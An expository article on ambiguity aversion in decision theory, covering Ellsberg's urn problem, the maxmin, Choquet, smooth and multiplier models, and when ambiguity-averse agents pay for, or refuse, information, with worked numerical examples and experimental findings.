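# Ambiguity aversion and the drive for information, control and predictability

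## What is ambiguity aversion, and why might it make an agent want information or control?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over otherwise similar bets with unknown ones. Someone who will bet $10 on a fair coin, but wants better terms before betting it on a coin of unknown bias, is ambiguity-averse. Economists and decision theorists have studied this preference since the early 1960s, mostly because it conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice. Psychologists and machine learning researchers began studying it later.

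An agent (anything that makes choices, such as a person, firm or machine) that dislikes unknown odds has reason to learn them, to avoid the bet and, if it can, to interfere with whatever determines the outcome. The definition of ambiguity aversion alone doesn't specify which of these the agent will choose.

The standard theory comes from Leonard Savage, who proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences among bets obey certain axioms, the agent behaves as though it had a single probability for every event and maximized expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values each outcome. Such an agent is indifferent between betting on the fair coin and betting on the coin of unknown bias, as long as it has no reason to favour heads or tails. John Maynard Keynes had already argued in 1921 that a person setting out for a walk may be unable to say whether rain is more likely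 than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, treat Keynes's theory as the earliest formal statement of beliefs that numerical probabilities cannot represent.

### Ellsberg's two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. Urn I contains 100 balls, each red or black, but the person choosing knows nothing about the ratio. Urn II contains 50 red balls and 50 black. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100 and a wrong one pays nothing. Within either urn, people typically don't care which colour they bet on. Ellsberg then asked which urn they would rather use for a bet on red, and which for a bet on black. Most of the people he asked, under conditions he described as nonexperimental, chose Urn II both times. A small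 minority chose Urn I both times, and others were indifferent.

Suppose the majority assigned a probability p to drawing red from Urn I. Choosing Urn II for the red bet means that p is below 1/2. Black then has probability 1 − p, which is above 1/2, so they ought to choose Urn I for the black bet. They don't, so no value of p fits both choices. Their attitudes to money and risk can't explain this, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. Suspecting that somebody has stacked Urn I against them can't explain it either, unless the stacking changes with the colour they bet on. The minority who prefer Urn I both times are also inconsistent, because their choices require red and black to each have a probability above 1/2.

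### How common it is, and whether it is a mistake

Later experiments found the majority pattern in students and, as Machina and Siniscalchi recount, in business owners, actuaries and executives. The pattern weakens when people price each bet separately instead of comparing the two side by side. It can also reverse when the known chance of winning is only one in ten, with many people preferring the unknown odds because they might be better.

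Ambiguity aversion seems to be mild on average. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalysed an experiment in which 154 subjects spread a budget over three assets, each paying out in one of three states, with a known probability for only one of the states. They fitted a model that puts some weight on the worst case and the rest on the best case. The best-fitting weight on the worst case clustered just above one half, the value at which aversion disappears. The ambiguity model better described 42.9 percent of the subjects, while a single set of probabilities better described 44.8 percent. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, are more sceptical. They looked for the points at which people become indifferent between known and unknown odds, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon.

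Theorists have disputed from the start whether the preference is rational. When Ellsberg put his urn problem to the leading theorists of the day, Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to Savage's axioms, Jacob Marschak violated them happily, and Howard Raiffa violated them but felt guilty. Raiffa then supplied the standard objection to the preference. A person can toss a fair coin and bet on red from Urn I if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. The chance of winning is then exactly 1/2 whatever Urn I contains, the same as for a bet on the known urn, so there seems to be no reason left to avoid the unknown one.

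One reply is that the agent has to stick to the coin's result. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent holds a plain bet on red from Urn I, which it dislikes, and it will want to toss again. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested how much of the behaviour remains once people understand Raiffa's argument. Their known urn held 49 white balls out of 100, so a bet on white would win slightly less often than the coin trick on an unknown urn of green and yellow balls. Some subjects could choose only a colour. Others could also leave the choice between green and yellow to a fair coin. A third party would toss it after the draw from the urns, and the experimenters would then carry out the bet for them. Before choosing, some subjects in each group watched two short videos, one explaining Raiffa's argument and the other explaining that the odds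 are unknown again once the coin has landed.

When the coin was not on offer, 45 percent bet on white without the videos and 58 percent with them. When it was on offer, which made white plainly the worse choice, 37 percent bet on white without the videos and 23 percent with them. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many people misunderstand the problem at first, and that on reflection people find ambiguity aversion appealing. The evidence for the misunderstanding is good, but the evidence for the appeal is weaker. The rise from 45 to 58 percent could be due to chance (p = 0.142), and Raiffa's argument shown alone cut the share to 27 percent, so the preference is hardly settled. Still, the gap between 58 and 23 percent is hard to explain by confusion alone, because people had seen the same arguments and only the coin option differed, although this comparison was not part of the original plan.

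### Risk, ambiguity, hidden facts and surprise

"Uncertainty" covers several distinct things that an agent might want to reduce. Risk is uncertainty about an outcome whose probabilities are known, like a draw from Urn II. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, like a draw from Urn I. An agent can also be ignorant of the present state of the world, with or without ambiguity. The top card of a shuffled deck is already fixed, and a player who hasn't seen it still knows the chance that it is an ace. The contents of Urn I are also fixed, but the player has no agreed way to assign probabilities to them.

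Surprise, by contrast, describes a single observation after it has been made. Technically, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to that observation. Every toss of a fair coin produces one bit of surprise, although it involves no ambiguity. The economist George Shackle used the word differently. Machina and Siniscalchi illustrate his usage with his example of four equally qualified candidates for a job. Each has a probability of 1/4, so by the logarithmic measure any appointment carries two bits of surprise. Shackle put the surprise at zero, because nobody would be astonished whoever got the job, and it would still be zero with eight candidates.

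The distinctions matter because an act can reduce one of these without changing the others. Suppose someone opens Urn I and counts 50 red balls and 50 black. The count removes the ambiguity, but the next draw is as risky as a two-colour draw can be, and an agent that had already put the odds at even will find it exactly as surprising as before. An ambiguity-averse agent would welcome the count, but an agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would gain nothing from it.

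### Four models of the same choice

Economists have proposed many formulas that reproduce the majority's answers. Four recur throughout the literature, and a bet on red from Urn I can illustrate each one. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, any bet on Urn II is worth 0.5. A successful model must value bets on red and black from Urn I at less than 0.5 each.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin rule of 1989 replaces the single probability distribution with a set C of distributions that the agent holds possible, and ranks each bet f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

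V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

Here u is utility and E_p is the average under the distribution p. If C contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, the bet on red is worth 0.4. The bet on black is also worth 0.4, but its minimum comes from a different member of C. The agent values red as though the urn held 40 red balls, and black as though it held 60 red balls. Ellsberg had suggested a special case, a blend of the agent's best estimate with the worst case. An agent that gives 80 percent weight to an estimate of 1/2 and 20 percent to a worst case of zero also values each bet at 0.4.

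*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory (2024)* observes that a large set C can reflect how little the agent knows or how cautious it is. The difference matters for predicting the agent's demand for information, because information can reduce ignorance but won't necessarily reduce caution.

Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility, also from 1989, keeps a single measure of belief but lets it break the rule that probabilities add up. This measure, a capacity v, gives 0 to the impossible and 1 to the certain, and never gives an event less than it gives to a part of that event. For outcomes ranked from the best, x1, down to the worst, xn, the value of a bet is

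V(f) = u(x1) × v(x1) + the sum, for i from 2 to n, of u(xi) × [v(xi or better) − v(x(i−1) or better)]

With only two outcomes, this reduces to u(win) × v(win) + u(lose) × [1 − v(win)]. Suppose v(red) = v(black) = 0.4, u(win) = 1 and u(lose) = 0. Either bet on Urn I is then worth 0.4. The two v values add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is belief that the agent doesn't commit to either colour.

In the smooth model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005), the agent does have probabilities over the possible compositions of the urn, but it dislikes spread in the expected utilities that they produce:

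V(f) = sum over k of m_k × φ(E_pk[u(f)])

The weight m_k is the agent's probability that p_k is the true distribution, and φ is a function that curves downward when the agent is averse to ambiguity. Suppose that Urn I holds either 20 or 80 red balls with equal probability, and let φ be the square root. A bet on red is then worth ½√0.2 + ½√0.8, or about 0.67, for Urn I and √0.5, or about 0.71, for Urn II. Squaring the value for Urn I gives 0.45, so the agent treats that bet like one with a known 45% chance of winning. If φ were a straight line, the agent would simply maximize expected utility.

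Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's multiplier preferences start from one reference distribution q that the agent half trusts. The agent then imagines a malevolent Nature that may replace q with any other distribution p, at a charge that grows with the distance between them:

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + θ × R(p‖q) }

The distance R(p‖q) is the relative entropy, the average under p of log(p/q), and θ sets how heavily departures from q are penalized. The minimum has a closed form, −θ log E_q[exp(−u(f)/θ)]. With q at 50:50 and θ = 1, the bet on red is worth about 0.38. The minimizing p gives red a probability of 0.27, so the expected utility is 0.27 and the penalty adds 0.11. As θ grows, the value approaches 0.5. Machina and Siniscalchi note that if there are no lotteries with known odds for comparison, this agent's choices are exactly those of a more risk-averse expected-utility maximizer.

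### Avoiding, controlling, learning

Each of these formulas assigns a numerical value to a bet. None includes a term for how much the agent knows or a reward for learning more. An agent that values Urn I at 0.4 and Urn II at 0.5 takes Urn II, and the model includes no curiosity about what Urn I contains. To derive a demand for information, a theorist has to add looking as an available act, specify how the agent's beliefs change with what it sees, and work out whether looking before choosing has a higher value than choosing immediately. Deriving a demand for control takes the same steps, with an act that changes the urn in place of looking.

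An agent needs no such additions to avoid ambiguity. It can take the known urn or decline to play. It can also arrange its payoffs so that the ambiguous part no longer matters. Raiffa's coin does this, and the subjects studied by Dembo and colleagues could do it by holding equal amounts of the two assets with unknown odds. In the economist Truman Bewley's model, the agent keeps its status quo unless a change is better under every distribution it considers possible. For artificial agents, *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes a default policy that takes over when ambiguity is high, which can be simply to freeze. An agent that avoids ambiguity learns nothing about the unknown odds, so its reason for avoiding them remains. Ellsberg's questions allowed only avoidance, since nobody could look into Urn I or refill it. The classic evidence for ambiguity aversion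 is therefore evidence that people avoid ambiguity, but it leaves open whether they would pay to remove it.

Control means acting on the world so that fewer outcomes remain possible. An agent that empties Urn I and fills it with red balls wins its bet on red without learning what the urn used to contain. This removes the risk as well as the ambiguity, whereas counting the balls would remove only the ambiguity. Filling the urn with red raises the value of the bet from 0.5 to 1 for an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, and from 0.4 to 1 for the maxmin agent described above, so ambiguity aversion accounts for only 0.1 of the maxmin agent's gain of 0.6. Paying to have Urn I refilled with 50 balls of each colour would be clearer evidence of aversion, because the refill is worth 0.1 to the maxmin agent and nothing to the expected-utility maximizer.

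Learning changes an agent's beliefs about the urn without changing the urn itself. Grau-Moya and colleagues explain that as a maxmin agent gathers observations, the distributions in its set converge, so taking the minimum over them matters less and ambiguity turns into risk. The agent can therefore benefit from gathering information, though under some conditions an ambiguity-averse agent will turn down even free information.

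Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *The Price for Information about Probabilities and its Relation with Capacities*, derive the price an agent would pay to learn the composition of an urn before betting on it. The agent must play the bet either way, so the information cannot improve its decision, and an expected-utility maximizer would pay nothing. A risk-neutral but ambiguity-averse Choquet agent will pay half the prize multiplied by the missing belief, 1 − v(red) − v(black). With $100 at stake and 0.2 missing, that is $10. Risk aversion lowers the price, because the agent takes a sure loss and still faces a gamble as risky as before. If the agent may withdraw after learning the odds, the information has further value because it can improve the decision, which an expected-utility maximizer would also value.

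The $10 figure depends on when the agent applies its caution. In Attanasi and Montesano's account, the agent compares an ambiguous bet with a lottery whose odds are known, and prefers the lottery. A maxmin agent with the same 0.4 valuation could apply its worst case one step earlier, to what it might find in the urn. At worst the urn holds 40 red balls. Looking won't change that, and the agent has to play anyway, so looking is worth nothing to it.

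## When will an ambiguity-averse agent pay more for information?

Agents with no aversion to ambiguity also pay for information, because it can help them choose better. To find out what ambiguity aversion adds, one has to know how much an agent would pay without it.

### What information is worth to a Bayesian agent

A Bayesian agent maximizes expected utility, as in Savage's theory, and updates by conditionalization, which means that after observing e, it replaces the probability of each event with its probability given e. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that such an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms notes that Savage had already proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s.

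The proof compares two quantities. Write a for an act and e for a possible observation.

Choosing now: max over a of { sum over e of P(e) × E[u(a) | e] }

Looking first: sum over e of P(e) × { max over a of E[u(a) | e] }

The two totals differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum. An agent that chooses now has to pick the same act for every possible observation, while an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each. Looking first therefore can't give a smaller total, and the totals are equal only if one act is best whatever the agent sees.

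Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a bet that wins or loses $1 on a horse. Suppose the horse has an even chance of winning, and a tipster forecasts a win half the time and is right 80 percent of the time. Without the tip, the bet is worth nothing on average. An agent that hears the tip bets only when the forecast is favourable, and then expects to gain 60 cents. Because that happens half the time, the tip is worth up to 30 cents. If the tipster were right only half the time, the tip would be worth nothing.

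Information is "free" only if it has no costs at all, including time and missed opportunities. Gathering it must also not change the facts. Skyrms gives the example of a film comedian who has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act, which rules out a prisoner who expects his captor to tamper with his brain first. Finally, the theorem requires Savage's kind of decision theory. It fails in Richard Jeffrey's, where an agent treats its own acts as evidence about the state of the world.

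Ahmed and Salow describe another, stranger exception. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance narrows its position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the viewer now thinks an even number is twice as likely as an odd one, pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 on an even number, and loses. If the hand is at an even number, the viewer bets on odd and loses in the same way. A person who hasn't looked values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither, so anyone who looks is certain to end up 60 cents worse off. The example requires that viewers can't tell exactly what they have learned, since otherwise they could work out that the hand was at 53. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can be like that, and so whether the theorem holds in such cases.

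None of these exceptions involves ambiguity. In the ordinary case, the theorem implies that a Bayesian agent pays for information only if it might change the agent's choice. For example, an agent betting on Ellsberg's Urn I for a $100 prize might consider all compositions equally likely. Learning the composition before picking a colour would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 75 percent, so the information is worth about $25. It is worth nothing if the agent has already committed to red.

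### Snow's result

An ambiguity-averse agent may pay for information even when the Bayesian agent wouldn't. In *Ambiguity and the value of information*, Snow (2010) used a version of the smooth model to prove that information that resolves ambiguity becomes more valuable as ambiguity or the agent's aversion to it increases. Bricet (2018) explains in *The price for instrumentally valuable information* that greater ambiguity here means the possible odds are further apart but have the same average, and that the information reduces the ambiguity without changing what the agent expects.

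The smooth model's earlier example, with 20 or 80 red balls and the square root for φ, shows both effects. The bet on red was equivalent to a known 45 percent chance of winning, so with $100 at stake a risk-neutral agent would pay $5 to replace the unknown odds with a known 50 percent chance. If the urn holds either 0 or 100 red balls, the average is still 50, but the bet is equivalent to only a 25 percent chance and the agent would pay $25. If the urn still holds 20 or 80 but φ is the logarithm, which curves more sharply than the square root, the bet is equivalent to a 40 percent chance and the agent would pay $10.

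The condition about expectations matters a lot. Counting the balls in this urn would reveal 20 or 80 red ones, never 50. Suppose the agent must bet on red whatever it finds, and that before counting it applies φ to each possible finding. It then values the bet at $45 whether it counts or not, so counting is worth nothing. Suppose instead that it can choose its colour after counting. Both findings then give it an 80 percent chance of winning, so counting raises the value of its position from $45 to $80. This is a gain of $35, compared with $30 for a Bayesian agent. Ambiguity aversion adds $5 to the demand for information here because the agent will be equally well off whichever composition it discovers.

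Whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers the value of a genetic test depends on where the model places the ambiguity. *Value and demand for genetic information and ambiguity aversion revisited* (Felder and Sevim, 2024) uses the smooth model to show that ambiguity aversion makes a test more valuable to people who think they are unlikely to carry a mutation. In an extension of the model, the ambiguity comes only with new information, since nobody knows beforehand what the test will find. Ambiguity aversion then lowers the test's value, and people may avoid testing. Felder and Sevim suggest that this could explain why few people take genetic tests, if the effect is strong enough.

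### The price of knowing the odds of an unavoidable bet

To derive their price for information about an urn's composition, Attanasi and Montesano compare a bet with and without that information. The agent gets a high prize H if the ball drawn is its colour, green or blue, and a low prize L otherwise. It may pay V to learn the proportion of the two colours, but it can't withdraw from the bet or switch colours.

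Take a risk-neutral Choquet agent with capacities v(green) and v(blue). Without the information, it values a bet on green at L + (H − L) × v(green). With the information, it faces an ordinary lottery with some known probability p of green, worth L + (H − L) × p − V. At the highest price it will pay, the two are equal:

V = (H − L) × [p − v(green)]

The same argument for a bet on blue, which has probability 1 − p, gives

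V = (H − L) × [1 − p − v(blue)]

The agent knows equally little about the two colours, so Attanasi and Montesano assume that it would pay the same for either bet. Adding the equations then removes p:

V = ½ × (H − L) × [1 − v(green) − v(blue)]

With prizes of $100 and $0 and a capacity of 0.3 for each colour, the price is ½ × $100 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.3), or $20. A Bayesian agent's two capacities add up to 1, so its price is zero, whatever its attitude to risk. The price is highest, at $50, for an agent that gives both colours a capacity of zero.

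When the capacities are equal, both equations can hold only if p is 1/2. The agent is in effect paying to exchange an unknown urn for one with even odds, which is close to Snow's condition that information does not change expectations. This is also why the price is positive here but zero for the earlier maxmin agent, which assumed the worst about what it might find.

Risk aversion can lower the price the agent will pay. Suppose it starts with $25 and its utility is the square root of its final wealth. With capacities of 0.3 each, it will pay about $14.70 instead of $20, because if it loses, the payment comes out of its last $25, when each dollar matters most. So a strong demand for insurance doesn't imply a strong demand for this kind of information.

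The Choquet model supports only part of Snow's claim about the amount of ambiguity. Suppose the agent knows that at least 20 of the 100 balls are green and at least 20 are blue. Its capacities must now add up to at least 0.4, so the highest possible price falls from $50 to $30. But an agent whose capacities added up to 0.6 before it knew this would have paid $20, and could now pay anything from $0 to $30. The model rules out a price increase only for agents whose capacities originally added up to 0.4 or less.

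### What changes when the agent can decline the bet

Attanasi and Montesano also consider an agent that has to pay to play but may withdraw if it buys the information and dislikes the odds. Suppose playing costs $50 and every composition is equally likely. A risk-neutral Bayesian agent would withdraw whenever fewer than half the balls were its colour, and would pay about $12.50 for the information. The agent with capacities of 0.3 would pay about $32.50, the same $12.50 plus the $20 from before.

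In this setup, however, only an agent that buys information may withdraw. If an agent that buys nothing may withdraw too, the extra $20 disappears. The ambiguity-averse agent would then withdraw and get zero rather than play blind, which it values at a loss of $20. Playing blind is also worth zero to the Bayesian agent, so both would pay $12.50 for the information.

Other alternatives can make the ambiguity-averse agent pay less. Suppose the agent can take a sure $40 or bet on green, which pays $100 if the drawn ball is green and nothing if it is blue. It can also pay to see the ball's colour before choosing. After looking, it would bet and get $100 if the ball is green, and take the $40 if it is blue. The Bayesian agent with even odds values this plan at $70. Without looking it would bet, which is worth $50, so seeing the ball is worth $20 to it.

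The agent with a capacity of 0.3 for green values the same plan at 40 + 60 × 0.3, or $58. Without looking, it would take the sure $40, because it values the bet at only $30. Seeing the ball is therefore worth $18 to this agent, $2 less than to the Bayesian one. Ambiguity aversion lowers the value of looking first by $12, because the agent doesn't know the odds of a green ball. It lowers the value of betting without looking by $20, but the agent can take the $40 instead, so the value of choosing without looking falls by only $10.

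More aversion doesn't always mean a lower price, as other capacities for green show:

| Capacity for green | Value without looking | Value of looking first | Highest price for looking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (Bayesian) | $50 | $70 | $20 |
| 0.4 | $40 | $64 | $24 |
| 0.3 | $40 | $58 | $18 |
| 0.2 | $40 | $52 | $12 |
| 0 | $40 | $40 | $0 |

A mildly averse agent still prefers the bet to the sure $40, or nearly does, and pays more than the Bayesian agent to avoid betting without information. A strongly averse agent already prefers the sure $40 and thinks information is unlikely to change its choice.

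These numbers are consistent with Snow. Seeing the ball changes the agent's expectations completely because it reveals the outcome, and what the agent will see is as ambiguous beforehand as the urn. If the agent instead learned that the urn held exactly 50 balls of each colour, the Bayesian agent would pay nothing for the information. The agent with a capacity of 0.3 would pay $10, because it would give up the sure $40 for a bet now worth $50. Without the sure sum, it would pay $20. The sure sum limits what the more averse agent will pay for this kind of information, but doesn't make it pay less than the Bayesian agent.

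If the agent may bet on either colour after seeing the ball, it wins $100 for certain. Looking is then worth $60 to the ambiguity-averse agent and $50 to the Bayesian one, even with the sure $40 on offer. So ambiguity aversion reliably raises the amount an agent will pay for information when the information removes its exposure to the unknown odds. It can lower that amount when a safe alternative is available and the benefit of looking depends on those odds.

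### Measuring the price in experiments

*An experiment on the evaluation of information under risk and ambiguity* (1996) used almost the same design as the example with the sure $40. In it, 157 students said how much they would pay to learn which of two states had occurred, before choosing between a sure sum and a lottery. The lotteries varied in ambiguity. The experiment didn't find the pessimism that Choquet expected utility predicts. This counts against the model as a description of the students, but willingness to pay is a poor measure of ambiguity aversion when a sure sum is available. In the $40 example, an agent with a capacity of one third for green would pay $20, the same as a Bayesian.

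More recently, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (2023) found that the value people put on information correlates with their ambiguity aversion, although that value can be negative when the information makes hedging impossible.

In a 2018 review, Bricet found little evidence on how attitudes to ambiguity affect what people will pay for information. The related results she describes are mixed. Eliaz and Schotter found in 2010 that people pay for information that won't affect their decision. An ambiguity-averse agent might do this, but a Bayesian agent wouldn't. Ambuehl and Li found that people respond too little to improvements in the quality of information but strongly prefer information that removes all uncertainty. Hoffman found low demand for information among people who were overconfident about what they already knew. Trautmann and Zeckhauser found that people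 passed up chances to learn about an ambiguous urn and chose the known one, even when they could have resolved the ambiguity completely. All of these patterns, except perhaps the last, can be explained without ambiguity aversion.

Bricet proposes a design that could separate the demand for information due to ambiguity aversion from ordinary demand. Subjects bet on the colour of a ball drawn from a bag of 100 red and blue balls, and receive €15 if they are right and €5 if wrong. One bag holds 50 of each colour. Another is filled by a lottery, and subjects know that every composition is equally likely. A number drawn from a pool of 200 sets the composition of the ambiguous bag, and subjects know only that every number from 0 to 100 appears in the pool at least once. Subjects then state the sure sum they would accept in place of the bet, first without information and then with varying numbers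 of sample draws from the bag. The increase in that sum measures what the draws are worth to them.

The bag with equally likely compositions is the baseline. A risk-neutral Bayesian agent would pay about €1.70 for a single draw from it and about €2.50 to learn its full contents. The agent would pay the same amounts for the ambiguous bag if it thought all of that bag's compositions were equally likely too. If subjects pay more for draws from the ambiguous bag, that would be evidence that ambiguity itself drives the demand, although they might also pay more because they have different beliefs about how the experimenter filled the bag.

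How to pay subjects is a problem in all such experiments. Experimenters often ask many questions and pay out on one chosen at random, but in an ambiguous setting people may not answer truthfully, because the random choice can work as a hedge, like Raiffa's coin. Bricet uses a different payment procedure to avoid this. Bricet also asks subjects to fix in advance how they will bet after each possible sample, because an ambiguity-averse person who can't commit to a plan may refuse information.

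### Buying information in a market

In a market, investors can also learn from prices, which reflect what other investors know. In Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 model, this weakens the demand for information, because when more investors pay for research, the rest can learn more from the price for free.

Mele and Sangiorgi (2015), in *Uncertainty, Information Acquisition, and Price Swings in Asset Markets*, show that ambiguity aversion can reverse this effect. They illustrate the reason with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet that pays $1 unless the ball drawn is red has a 2/3 chance of winning, with no ambiguity. Suppose everyone then learns that the ball isn't black. It must be red or yellow, so the chance of winning is zero if the urn has no yellow balls, 1/2 if it has 30, and 2/3 if it has 60. Knowing the ratio of black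 to yellow therefore matters a great deal for valuing the bet, but only once the news arrives.

In the market, the price takes the place of the news. An asset pays θ + ε, where ε is ordinary noise with a known distribution. Investors can observe θ at a cost, and those who don't pay know only that its mean lies in an interval. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so a low price could mean that informed investors have seen a low θ or that a lot of the asset is for sale. Because uninformed investors don't know the mean of θ, they can't tell how much of the low price to attribute to each cause. They follow the maxmin rule, so they buy only if the price is below their lowest estimate of the asset's expected payoff, sell only if it is above their highest, and otherwise don't trade.

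Information therefore has two benefits in this model. It reduces risk, and this benefit shrinks as more investors become informed, as in Grossman and Stiglitz. It also removes the ambiguity that stops an investor from interpreting the price, and this benefit grows as the price contains more information. If the range of possible means is wide enough, the second effect outweighs the first, and each investor's purchase of information gives the others more reason to buy it.

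The same market can then settle with few informed investors or with many, and a small increase in ambiguity can tip it from one state to the other. Mele and Sangiorgi predict from their model that after a series of such increases, prices will first fall as uninformed investors withdraw, then rally as more of them pay for information. The effect requires aversion as well as ambiguity. In a version with smooth preferences, when investors are unsure of the mean but neutral towards ambiguity, one investor's purchase of information doesn't encourage others to buy it.

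## When would an ambiguity-averse agent refuse free information?

In Mele and Sangiorgi's urn, the news that the ball wasn't black made an unambiguous bet ambiguous. Someone who held that bet and couldn't pay to learn more might have preferred not to hear the news. An ambiguity-averse agent that expects news of this kind may refuse it even when it is free, which Good's theorem rules out for a Bayesian agent.

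### A signal that makes a fair coin ambiguous

Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs $4 and pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails. A second coin has an unknown chance b of landing heads, anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both coins out of sight and offers to say, for free, whether they landed the same way. The agent is risk-neutral and follows the maxmin rule.

Without the signal, the bet is worth ½ × $10 − $4 = $1, so the agent takes it. Now suppose the agent hears that the coins match. The first coin landed heads only if the second one did too, and Bayes' rule gives

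P(heads | match) = ½b / [½b + ½(1 − b)] = b

If the coins differ, the chance of heads is 1 − b. After either signal, the chance of heads, which was exactly 1/2 before, could be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case the bet is sure to lose $4, so the agent declines it and gets nothing. Hearing the signal therefore costs the agent $1. It can foresee this, so it would pay up to $1 not to hear the signal.

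Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman named this effect dilation in 1993. An observation dilates the probability of an event if every possible result widens the range of probabilities for that event. Nothing similar can happen to a Bayesian agent, because its probabilities after the possible results must average to its prior probability. The same is true for each value of b, since b and 1 − b average 1/2. But the maxmin agent uses the worst value of b for the signal it has heard, which is 0 after a match and 1 after a mismatch.

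The agent in this example updates every distribution in its set separately, which economists call full Bayesian updating. The main alternative is to keep only the distributions that gave the highest probability to what the agent observed. That makes no difference here, because a match has probability 1/2 for every value of b, so the agent would discard nothing. *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) makes the same point about an equivalent case.

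### Lost hedges and broken plans

One reason to refuse the signal is that it removes a hedge. Before the signal, a low value of b hurts a bet on heads if the coins match and helps it by the same amount if they differ, so the agent can ignore b. Once the agent knows whether the coins match, only one of these effects remains, and the agent can no longer ignore b.

Even an agent with no decision to make can be averse to information that removes a hedge. *Preferences for Partial Information and Ambiguity* (Li, 2015) uses a similar urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet that pays $1 on green or yellow is worth about 67 cents. Suppose the agent already holds this bet and will hear whether the ball is yellow before it learns the final result. If the ball is yellow, the bet is worth $1. If it isn't, the worst case is that the urn has no green balls, and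 the bet is worth nothing. Before the agent hears anything, its worst case is that the urn has no yellow balls, so it is certain to hear that the ball isn't yellow. The value of the bet therefore falls from 67 cents to zero, although the 60 balls can't lack both green and yellow.

Li proves that an agent that evaluates bets in this stepwise way dislikes partial information exactly when it prefers a bet on a whole event to separate bets on its parts. The maxmin agent values the bet on green or yellow at 67 cents, but would pay nothing for a bet on either color alone. Ambiguity-averse maxmin and Choquet agents have this preference, but an agent with multiplier preferences doesn't, and is indifferent to partial information. In Li's model, agents always welcome full information about the outcome.

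The other reason for refusal is dynamic inconsistency, which means that an agent's later choices depart from the plan it would make now. Consider the plan of betting on the fair coin whatever the signal turns out to be. Its expected profit is

½ × (10b − 4) + ½ × [10(1 − b) − 4] = 1

for every value of b, so the agent thinks the plan is a good one. After hearing that the coins match, however, it considers only the first bracket, which could be as low as −4, and it abandons the plan. After a mismatch it does the same because of the second bracket. By refusing the signal, the agent stops itself from making a choice that it now thinks is wrong.

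One of these reasons can apply without the other. Suppose the agent knows that b is between 0.45 and 0.55. After either signal the bet is worth at least 50 cents, so the agent will stick to its plan and take it. An agent that evaluates bets in Li's stepwise way would still pay up to 50 cents to avoid the signal, because the signal will lower the bet's value by that much. An agent that predicts its later choices but judges them by its present beliefs would pay nothing, since it will bet either way and the plan is worth $1.

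### Three remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is for the agent to leave binding instructions to bet regardless of the signal. If it can do this, it can hear the signal without losing anything. But once it hears the signal, it will want to withdraw the instructions. Before the signal, it valued the bet at $1. Whichever signal it hears, it will then value the bet at −$4 and be willing to pay up to $4 to cancel it.

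Another remedy is to change the agent's beliefs. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that a maxmin agent will follow its plans if its set of distributions is rectangular. A set is rectangular if combining any signal probabilities it allows with any belief the agent might hold after each signal always gives a distribution already in the set.

The set in the coin example isn't rectangular. Heads is impossible after a match if b = 0 and impossible after a mismatch if b = 1, but no distribution in the set makes heads impossible after both. To make the set rectangular, the agent must add a distribution that does, which means the first coin never lands heads under it. The bet is then worth −$4 from the start. The agent declines it with or without the signal, so it no longer has a reason to avoid the signal. But it now treats a coin it knows to be fair as completely ambiguous, and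 has given up a bet that was worth $1.

Whether an agent's beliefs are rectangular also depends on the order in which it expects to learn things. Lim (2026) notes in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that if every observation is possible whatever the truth is, a set of beliefs built from more than one prior can't be rectangular both when the agent sees the data before learning the truth and when it learns the truth first.

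A third approach keeps the original set but changes how the agent updates it. Under the rules that Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed in 2007 and 2009, the agent forms the best plan before the signal and then updates in a way that keeps the plan optimal. In the coin example, it hears the signal and bets. But its choice now depends on events it knows didn't happen. After a match, it bets because it would also have bet after a mismatch. If someone had offered it the same bet only after a match, it would have declined, even though its evidence and the possible payoffs would have been the same.

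Keeping to the plan protects an agent from manipulation. In *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng 2021), a politician wants a voter to choose the status quo over a new policy, which will turn out well or badly depending on which of two equally likely states is true. Without further information, the voter prefers the new policy. If the voter must know exactly how the politician's experiment works, the politician's best design leads the voter to choose the status quo three quarters of the time. But the politician could also send a message that reveals the state perfectly, without specifying which message stands for which state. A maxmin voter who updates every distribution separately then has no idea which state is true, whatever the message, and always chooses the status quo.

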